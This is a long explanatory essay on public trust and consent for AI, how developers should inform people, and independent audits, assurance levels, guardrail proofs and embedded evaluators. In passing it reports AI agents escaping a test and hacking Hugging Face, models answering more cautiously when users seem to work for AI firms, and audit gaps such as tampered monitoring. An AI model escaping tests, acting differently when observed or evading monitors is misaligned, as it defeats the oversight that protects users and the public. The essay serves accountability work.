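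The teachers' union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders were among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. The declaration on a related campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, still sets both conditions and would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Some politicians have proposed an outright ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8, 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, supports a ban because of the danger of extinction, an argument that would apply even if the public were enthusiastic about superintelligence.

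### What company leaders say about distrust

The heads of the leading companies know that they lack the public's trust. In an August 2026 post, Dario Amodei called this a "crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought advertising would not help. He wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer", and that until then companies should be honest about the risks.

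Altman's public statements have varied. In August he told a podcaster that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He also parodied his industry's message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". On September 15 he said that the world was right to be afraid of AI but "should trust that we are going to do the right thing", according to The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026). On another podcast he said that American scepticism of the technology industry's power was probably good in some ways but had "gone a little far", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*.

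None of these remarks gives the public a way to say no. A cure for cancer would be excellent evidence of competence, but a grateful patient could still object to the risks of the next model. In his September appeal, Altman asked for default trust about the dangers for which it is hardest to justify. His August remark is closest to the view in this section, but people can control the future only through a procedure. Choosing whether to buy ChatGPT is a poor one because it leaves out people who are exposed to the risks but aren't customers. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that some commentators thought people understood the industry's bargain well enough and were rejecting it.

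### Whose agreement would count

Adult users can consent to risks that fall only on them if they know the main risks, have a reasonable alternative and can stop. No vote is necessary, and a majority that approved of chatbots could not consent on behalf of an adult who refused to use one. Parents decide for younger children, and teenagers should have a growing say. An employee whose manager requires them to use a chatbot has little choice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to such settings, where the right to withdraw means little if people lose their jobs for exercising it.

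Users can also consent only to their own risks. A parent who accepts OpenAI's terms cannot accept them for the classmate whom another user might attack, or for people on another continent who might die in a pandemic. Developers cannot ask all these people individually, and giving each of them a veto would again leave developers unable to release anything. A veto can also harm people without their consent, because some may die waiting for a useful product. The remaining option is a collective decision, which makes most sense for harms that are serious, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid by declining the product.

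A simple majority vote is the most obvious form of public agreement, but it can treat minorities badly. Imagine 100 people voting on a project that would bring 60 of them $100 each and cost the other 40 $1,000 each. It could pass by 60 votes to 40, even though the losses total $40,000 and the gains only $6,000. If the winners had to compensate the losers in full, they would vote against it. Fair sharing of gains and losses therefore protects people whom voting alone does not, though no scheme could compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

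Elected legislatures meet van de Poel's condition of approval by a democratically legitimate body. They can hire experts, protect minorities by law and reverse a decision if things go badly. But most voters choose representatives for reasons unrelated to AI, so their votes are weak evidence that they accept a particular risk.

Citizens' assemblies can fill part of this gap. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard experts and advocates over several weekends and recommended liberalising the law. Such an assembly shows what ordinary people think after studying a question, which a poll cannot. But other citizens have not authorised its members to decide for them. On Lazar's account, the legislature or voters in a referendum would still have to adopt the result, as Irish voters did.

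The worst risks cross borders, and no national body can agree to them on behalf of people in other countries. After world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. An agreement between governments would still fall well short of consent from the people exposed to these risks, especially in countries without free elections.

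The public might also refuse something safe, just as many Americans distrust genetically modified food. If the same happened with AI, requiring the public's agreement would deprive people of benefits. Defenders of the requirement can answer that people may have good reasons to refuse a safe product, such as not wanting a few companies to control it. That answer is much weaker when the refusal rests on a factual mistake and sick people are harmed as a result.

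### Agreement won by advertising or lobbying

A company that must win the public's agreement has a reason to manipulate the public. If approval is worth *V* to the company, a campaign that costs *C* and raises the chance of approval by *d* pays for itself when

*C* < *d* × *V*

For a model worth $10 billion, a $100 million campaign is profitable if it raises the chance of approval by more than one percentage point, whether or not the campaign is truthful.

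Companies already have the motive, because they need customers and friendly laws. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasts OpenAI's talk of working within the democratic process with its conduct. The company lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act, and it backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harms if it published safety reports and had not caused the harms recklessly or intentionally. If the bill had passed, elected representatives would formally have agreed to it, but many of the people losing a right to sue would never have heard of it.

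Lazar's comparison with consent suggests that a legislature's approval is doubtful if the company hid a risk that would have changed the legislature's decision, just as a patient's consent doesn't count if the surgeon hid such a risk. Persuasion doesn't always invalidate agreement, since an advertisement can give true and relevant reasons, and lobbyists sometimes tell legislators things they need to know. It is harder to say exactly where informing people becomes manipulating them. At a minimum, the public should be able to see who lobbied for a decision, and opponents should have a fair chance to reply before the decision is made.

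Opponents of AI companies campaign too. The Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Some other signatories run AI companies. In medicine, a patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason because the refusal mostly affects the patient. But a public refusal also denies the technology to people who want it, so campaigners who bring about that refusal by misleading the public wrong those people as well.

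A neutral body could reduce these problems by writing the question, giving both sides equal time and asking again after a few years. It would need evidence from testers the companies do not control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* warns that the public will not see evaluators as independent or legitimate unless they have independent funding and guaranteed access. Even then, the developer would hold much of the relevant evidence, and people's agreement would not be informed if they had not heard the most damaging parts of it.

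## The case for informing people instead of persuading them

Onora O'Neill thinks a company that needs the public's agreement or business should try to deserve people's trust and give them evidence to judge whether it does. Companies in this position usually try to win people over instead. By O'Neill's standard, OpenAI owes a parent an honest account of how well its safeguards work, including facts that might put the parent off. It does not have to persuade the parent to agree, so a refusal would not mean it had failed.

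### Why more trust is the wrong goal

O'Neill begins with the polls that seem to show a crisis of trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she remarks that the sensible reply to someone who asks whether you trust fishmongers is "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A poll combines such judgements into one attitude. Pew's finding that 59% of Americans have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly therefore doesn't show a parent whether OpenAI's alerts work. A product's popularity doesn't show this either. In *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, O'Neill answers "they jolly well can" to the advertiser's boast that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

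Trust is good only when it is deserved. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him and lost money. O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. A campaign that made the public trust every AI developer more would help only where the developer deserved it, and would do harm elsewhere.

O'Neill also rejects the idea that institutions should "rebuild trust". People decide for themselves whether to trust a company, so the company cannot rebuild their trust for them. It can only be competent, honest and reliable, and give them usable evidence that it is. Her example is the shop where she buys socks, which takes them back without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, and this shows that it believes what it says about its socks.

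An AI developer could copy the shop by promising, say, $1,000 to any family whose child talked about suicide without triggering an alert. If 100 teenagers talked about suicide in a month, a system that missed six would cost the company $6,000, and one that missed 60 would cost $60,000. The promise is evidence of good alerts because it costs a company less the better its alerts are, whereas advertising "stronger built-in safety protections" costs a good company and a bad one the same. But families could claim only if they found out about the failure, and money is a poor remedy for the death of a child.

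### What makes openness useful

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that publishing everything often fails to give people the evidence they need, because deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust. People trust doctors and relatives who keep plenty of things private. Publication can also encourage deception, since people who know that outsiders will read their words may distort the truth. Head teachers, for example, write bland references. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read a test report might write that the alerts have "room for improvement" when they do not work.

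Publishing more information also doesn't help readers who can't check it. O'Neill thinks we place trust well when we can trace a specific claim to a particular source and test it. When we can't, we become cynical and only half-believe what we're told, and we say we distrust a source while acting as if we trusted it. This fairly describes people who distrust chatbots but rarely check their answers.

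Medicine has the same problem. O'Neill describes consent forms so complicated that patients sign without understanding them. The signature protects the hospital from liability, but the doctors might earn more trust by explaining simply and honestly what they are going to do.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, turned similar concerns into criteria for research data, which should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable. A member of the group behind the criteria warned in a 2012 post, *An intelligently open enterprise*, that large-scale disclosure seldom achieves this. *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics* defines information as accessible if people can readily find it in a form they can use, intelligible if those who want to scrutinise it can understand it, and assessable if they can judge how reliable it is.

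System cards for leading models often run to more than 100 pages. At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, a parent would need about three and a half hours to read 100 pages. Anyone can download the card, but much of it is unintelligible to people who do not know how developers test models. Even a parent who understood every sentence could not assess its claims, because the company chose the tests, ran them and holds most of the transcripts. An independent researcher could learn much more from the same card, for instance by noticing that it omits a test included in last year's. The length is therefore a fault only if the developer treats this one document as fulfilling its duty to everyone.

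Parents need a shorter version of the safety information, but shortening it can mislead them. O'Neill's example is school league tables that count exam passes as if all exams were equally hard. Anyone designing a five-star safety rating for chatbots would likewise have to decide how many wrong homework answers are as bad as failing once to notice that a user needs help.

A single true statistic can also mislead. Imagine an alert system covering 10,000 teenagers, of whom 100 talk about suicide in a given month. It alerts the parents of 94 of them and sends false alarms about 50 others. The developer could truthfully call the system 99.4% accurate, because it handled 9,944 of the 10,000 teenagers correctly. But a system that never sent an alert would still be 99% accurate. Parents would learn more from hearing that the system misses six in every 100 teenagers who talk about suicide and that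 about one alert in three is a false alarm.

Good explanations take work, and the Royal Society group put the cost of preparing data properly for scrutiny and reuse at between 1% and 10% of research funding. For a $10 million testing programme, that would be $100,000 to $1 million. O'Neill also warns against splitting the work into audit for the professionals and "PR for the punters". A developer's page for parents should use the same evidence as its system card and link each figure to the test that produced it.

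### One announcement written three ways

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish persuasion from manipulation. To persuade someone rationally is to offer reasons that they can think about and evaluate. To manipulate someone is to influence their decision covertly and on purpose, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Informing is different from both, because the speaker is not trying to produce any particular decision. The developer of the imaginary alert system could announce it in each of these ways:

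- To inform: "In our tests, the alerts missed 6 in every 100 teenagers who talked about suicide, most often when they joked or used slang. About one alert in three was a false alarm. The alerts do not cover other apps or accounts. We ran these tests ourselves, and nobody outside the company has repeated them."
- To persuade: "We think your teenager should use our chatbot with alerts switched on. The alerts caught 94 in every 100 teenagers who talked about suicide in our tests, they are free, and a parent who knows early can help early."
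- To manipulate: "Thousands of parents near you already know that their children are safe tonight. Do you?" The company sends this at 11 p.m., only to parents whose own conversations with its chatbot suggest that they feel guilty about working late.

The worst part of the manipulative version is that a parent cannot see why it arrived that night, even though they can see that it plays on fear and on the wish to do what other parents do. Susser and colleagues say that people who discover this sort of influence feel "played", because they did not understand their own motives when they chose. On their account, lying is a special case of manipulation because it steers people by planting false beliefs. They do not condemn every design that affects a choice. Nutrition labels are acceptable because they work openly and help people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria may be manipulative,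 but the benefit could still justify it.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that it takes empirical tests to show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. That is reasonable, but the case against the late-night message does not depend on the results of such tests. The message gives parents no evidence about whether the alerts work, and a developer whose alerts never worked could send the same message.

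The problem with the persuasive version is less obvious, but a parent can weigh only the reasons the company gives, not the facts it leaves out. Every factual statement in that version is true, and Susser and colleagues think rational persuasion is almost always acceptable. Yet a developer that runs 20 tests, fails eight and describes only the 12 it passed can mislead everybody without saying anything false. One-sided argument does less harm in a courtroom because the other side can call its own witnesses. A parent can't do that, and the developer holds most of the evidence, so the developer has to present both sides.

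### Five rules for communicating evidence

In 2020 the journalist Michael Blastland and colleagues, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter, published five rules for experts who want to inform the public. Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy* quotes Spiegelhalter crediting O'Neill with the idea of "intelligent transparency". Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise the rules, which a developer could apply to its alerts as follows:

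- Inform, not persuade. Help parents decide whether the product suits their child, and accept that some will decide against it.
- Offer balance, not false balance. Give the benefits and the risks in proportion to the evidence. One engineer's hunch that the alerts are perfect does not deserve the same space as a test in which they failed.
- Disclose uncertainties. If the test conversations came from clinicians, say that real teenagers may write differently and that the true miss rate could be higher.
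- State the quality of the evidence. A company's test of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's test on real messages.
- Inoculate against misinformation. Correct likely mistakes in advance, above all the belief that a child must be fine if no alert has come.

Kerr and colleagues point out that informing and persuading often conflict, because the most persuasive message plays down whatever might weaken it. The two aims also call for different measures of success. A marketing team counts how many parents sign up, while a team that wanted to inform them would ask readers afterwards how often the alerts fail, and rewrite the page if most did not know. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group where several of the people who wrote the rules worked, says the goal is to let decision-makers make up their own minds. Experiments discussed later test whether people trust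 a speaker less for giving a balanced message.

Kerr and colleagues intend these rules for informing people who must make their own decisions from someone else's evidence, such as patients choosing a treatment or voters in a referendum. Parents deciding whether to rely on a safety claim are in the same position. Most advertising doesn't need the rules, because people can buy crisps without a statement of evidence quality. OpenAI therefore needn't follow them when it advertises ChatGPT's pleasant voice, but it should when it tells parents about suicide alerts.

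### Can a message be neutral?

Nobody can write a completely neutral announcement. Someone has to choose which harms to test for, which results to put first, and whether to write that the alerts catch 94 or miss six. Some of these choices reflect values. Suppose a more sensitive setting would catch 98 of the 100 teenagers instead of 94, but raise false alarms from 50 to 300 a month. The developer can't determine by testing which setting is better, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

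Intemann (2024) argues in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication* that experts should disclose the value judgements that could matter to their audience's decision. They need not disclose every judgement, just as doctors owe patients the truth but not every detail of their condition. By this standard, the developer should tell parents that it accepted more missed cases to avoid false alarms, since some parents would rather have more false alarms and fewer missed cases. It could also give parents a switch to choose between the two. Critics of disclosure say that laypeople still can't work out how an expert's values affected the results. Intemann accepts that disclosure is not enough by itself, but denies that hiding the values would give people better reasons to trust experts.

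In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. As Moore (2018) explains, John's reasoning is that many people have a false picture of how science works, so seeing ordinary scientific practice can make them reject sound results. John thinks this happened in "climategate", after someone published climate researchers' hacked emails. He would therefore have scientists "well-lead" the public, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it, towards beliefs that the evidence supports. An AI developer could similarly argue for leaving alarming test results out of a system card, on the grounds that an honest list of failures would needlessly frighten readers who believe that a safe model never fails a test.

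Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, responds to John and other "epistemic paternalists", who would let experts lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust. Even if climate scientists may do this, it is a bad model for AI companies, whose claims seldom get the independent checks that climate science does. If the public knew that developers hid bad results whenever they judged them misleading, a reassuring system card would mean little, because readers could not tell harmless omissions from serious ones. A better remedy, following Blastland's fifth rule, is to publish the bad results and explain what they do and do not imply.

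Persuasion has a place in emergencies. If someone tells a chatbot that they have just taken an overdose, it should urge them to call an ambulance rather than give them a balanced list of pros and cons. Pressure is justified there because the person has only minutes to act, nearly everyone would be grateful afterwards, and the speaker gains nothing from the choice. Little of this applies to a safety announcement. A parent choosing a chatbot has weeks to decide, other sensible parents choose differently, and the developer gains a user. Even in an emergency, speakers have reason not to lie. O'Neill mentions the shepherd boy who cried "Wolf!" and eventually lost his sheep because of his false alarms.

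### Warnings as persuasion

Critics complain that frightening warnings about a model can also advertise its power. A developer that says its new model could break into a bank's computers is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely good with software.

A developer that has built a dangerous model should say so, but an exaggerated warning would get the same publicity, so readers need details that somebody else can check. Suppose a model broke into a copy of a bank's network in three of 100 attempts, with its safeguards switched off and the bank's usual defences missing. "Our model can hack banks" would be a dramatic but poor summary of that result. An informative warning would include the success rate, the test conditions, how much the model adds to tools criminals already have, and what the company stands to gain if people believe the warning.

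Forecasts of catastrophe should also come with the reasoning behind them. To assess Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10%, people would need to know what sequence of events he had in mind, what evidence supported each step, and what would make him lower the figure. Even developers who think that disaster is near should inform people rather than persuade them. Their situation differs from that of someone dealing with an overdose, because people disagree deeply about how to respond to AI and developers have a stake in which response governments choose. The same standard applies to campaigners who want AI companies shut down.

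### Experts under scrutiny

O'Neill fears that openness will make experts invent reasons for public use while they carry on as before. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks openness can do worse damage by changing what experts do. Experts who must justify themselves to people without their training may choose only actions that those people will understand. For example, the American watchdog Charity Navigator long rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overheads such as staff and offices. Donors found this easy to grasp, so charities competed to cut these costs, even when they needed the staff to work well.

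A safety team could be pushed the same way. An experienced tester might sense something wrong in a model's replies to grieving teenagers before she can say what it is. If the company has to publish the share of harmful prompts its model refuses, her managers may prefer her to spend the week raising that number. Nguyen adds that some reasons make sense only to people with a shared experience. Teenagers might recognise a particular joke as a cry for help but be unable to prove it to a committee of adults.

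Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, and he does not want to abolish it. He calls it surveillance, and thinks it is most justified when the stakes are high, the people under scrutiny are likely to be biased, and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned. The harms at stake in AI and developers' commercial interests seem to meet the first two conditions easily. The general public is a less suitable overseer of technical work. But Nguyen thinks openness towards fellow experts is less intrusive, so the tester could show her transcripts to an outside psychologist, who might see the problem too. The public would still need results, such as how many alerts failed. Outsiders could sometimes change what they measure without notice, to keep a developer from improving only the published figure.

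In *Seeing without knowing*, the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford discuss ten limits of transparency and argue that seeing a system is not the same as knowing how it works or being able to govern it. Even if a developer publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained program, nobody can tell from reading them how it will answer a distressed child. Disclosure also does little for people who have no power to act on it. The Youth AI Safety Institute gave parents clear evidence that alerts had failed on its test accounts. Parents who read it could close their child's account but could not make OpenAI repair the alerts, and a classmate whom a user might attack could do neither.

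### When the product is the messenger

A parent may never see a developer's announcement and instead ask ChatGPT whether it is safe for a fifteen-year-old. O'Neill recalls that Socrates refused to publish because written words reach people who cannot question their author. A chatbot can answer questions, but it is unclear who stands behind the answers. If ChatGPT says that alerts arrive within an hour, the parent cannot tell whether OpenAI has committed to that or the model is mistaken. A developer could remove this doubt by publishing a short, dated list of safety statements that it stands behind and training its model to quote them.

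A chatbot is also well placed to manipulate people. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Facebook had to infer such feelings from posts and activity, but people tell chatbots about them directly, and a chatbot can adjust its next sentence to what they just said.

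OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules relevant to informing people rather than persuading them. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, requires Claude to be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and products as about anything else. Claude may consider legal, financial or reputational damage that its own behaviour could do to the company, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. Claude should also be open about itself and express no more confidence than it has. It must not exploit people's psychological weaknesses to influence them, or create false impressions by framing true statements selectively, which is a stricter rule on framing than many companies follow in their own press releases.

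OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. Models should be open about what they do and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that they should treat questions objectively and not adopt a slant just because they think the user wants to hear it. An anxious parent hoping for a yes should therefore get the same facts as a sceptical one. The August 18 edition had already added a section on the model's capabilities and limits. To answer the parent honestly, ChatGPT would have to admit that it cannot see how often it fails other users.

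These documents do not remove the conflict of interest, because each company writes the rules for what its own model tells users. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. That goal could favour candour, since a model that lies about its maker may cause a scandal, but it could also favour saying little about a failure. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the new edition. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can check more easily whether a model has followed a rule than whether it has a virtue, though good character might help with questions the rules don't cover.

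Outsiders can test part of this. They could write 500 reports of invented safety failures and ask a model to assess each one twice, once with its maker's name in the report and once with a competitor's. Readers who cannot see the names would pick the gentler assessment in each pair. An impartial model should be gentler on its maker in about 250 pairs, and the probability of it being so in 300 or more by chance is less than one in 100,000. But this test reveals only bias in how the model judges facts it has been given. It would not reveal a recent failure that the developer had never made public, because neither the model nor the testers would know about it.

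## The case for replacing trust with outside checks

Outside inspectors may find failures that a developer keeps to itself. Airline passengers already depend on such inspectors, and some critics of AI companies want the same arrangement for safety claims. They argue that users should not have to trust a company that someone competent and independent could inspect for them, so a developer's duty to users is more to let inspectors in than to offer reassurance. Even a candid system card or a careful safety case comes from a company that gains if people believe it.

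### From verifiable claims to audits

An early statement of this view is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked on policy at OpenAI. Many AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether they followed them. The report asked developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning statements that could be false and that people can test against evidence. For example, "Staff review flagged conversations within an hour" is verifiable, provided somebody outside the company can see the time records, while "We take teenagers' safety seriously" is too vague to test.

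The report described many ways to verify such claims, from rewards for people who find flaws to precise measurement of the computing power a company uses. It also argued that outside checks matter among developers as well as to users, because a developer has less reason to skip safety work when it can see its rivals doing theirs. But it said that nobody can verify every important claim, and that trustworthiness also depends on a developer's values and on what recourse it offers the people it affects. Its first recommendation was a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

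Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he said AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out what an audit of a leading developer should involve. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because some details have to stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. Auditors could study the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books.

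They also want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. If OpenAI halved the number of staff who review its parental alerts, an auditor who tested only the software would not notice.

Because some audits go much deeper than others, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
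| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff from several teams | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
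| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections, with several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

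For the parental alerts, an AAL-1 auditor could send test messages and read OpenAI's description of its review process. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of OpenAI's own tests, interview the reviewers, and confirm that teenagers use the same software it tested. At AAL-3 the auditor could follow the alerts for years and look into anything that seemed wrong. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that OpenAI might be trying to cheat.

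Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate fraud, so the audits available today still require some trust in the company's honesty.

A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a developer that advertised itself as "audited to AAL-3" would tell users very little about its safety. According to the paper, an audit's conclusions should also lapse when the facts behind them change, which could happen within days for an AI system.

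Cost is a weak objection to the lower levels. For a product with 10 million teenage users, a $1 million audit would cost ten cents per teenager.

### Proof that a safeguard ran

Auditors sample a company's work, but a safeguard has to run in every conversation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe an automatic check for one narrow kind of safety claim. They consider a developer that advertises a guardrail, a program that screens what an AI system reads and writes, and then skips it or runs a weaker version. Their check uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can report exactly which program it is running. It has five steps:

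1. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into the sealed area. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
2. The developer adds its own AI system, which stays private and runs behind the guardrail.
3. For each reply, the program computes another hash from the user's message and the reply.
4. The hardware signs both hashes with a key that the developer does not hold.
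5. The user computes the same hashes from the public program, the message and the reply, compares them, and checks the signature.

If everything matches, the user knows that the advertised guardrail ran before the reply appeared. In simulated attacks, the check caught all ten attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed document, and all 100 attempts to alter the reply. Responses were about a third slower, and renting a suitable server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

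The researchers warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety, because a guardrail can run and still fail. The content filter they used caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data, so the other 46% would have got through with a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and build a system that gets around it.

Users would also still have to trust someone. In the experiment, they had to trust Amazon, whose cloud service measured the program and protected the signing key, and the companies behind any outside models the program called. The researchers expect that most casual users would rely on the technical community's opinion of a guardrail rather than judge its quality themselves.

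With this kind of proof, a teenager's phone could confirm that a suicide filter had screened every conversation. The proof would show that the company hadn't switched the filter off to save money, but the filter could still have missed something.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Early outside checks on leading AI models were modest. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. One of the first outside evaluators was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had only run informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues still found that evaluators often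 had limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Companies offered outsiders much more access after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like that of its own risk staff. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

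The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, made outside evaluation a formal commitment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

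Anthropic brought in its embedded evaluators in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

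METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Zvi welcomes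 these projects but notes that none of them examines whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

These efforts offer little to the parent of a fifteen-year-old. None of the four projects tests whether parental alerts arrive. Brundage and colleagues wanted audits to cover addiction and self-harm as well as weapons and hacking, but OpenAI's first assessments cover models that might work against their makers, and the risks named in the accord are cyber, biological and chemical threats.

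### Who sees what

OpenAI's evaluators see less of the company than its employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

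These limits matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. Evaluators with a list of approved contacts can examine a problem that OpenAI knows about and is willing to discuss, but they may never meet the engineer who is worried about something else. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, makes a similar point in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). In his view, giving auditors a million documents achieves no more than giving them nothing, because they primarily need access to people.

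Chiodo also worries that auditors who work in a company's offices and socialise with its staff may find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Rotating the team would help, though each new group would have to learn how the company works. The Youth AI Safety Institute had no such ties to OpenAI, but it could not look inside the company to find out why the alerts had failed.

The model may also behave differently with evaluators. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user seemed to work for. The differences were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An evaluator with an employee's access may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

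### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on a company's staff need them to speak freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, while they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

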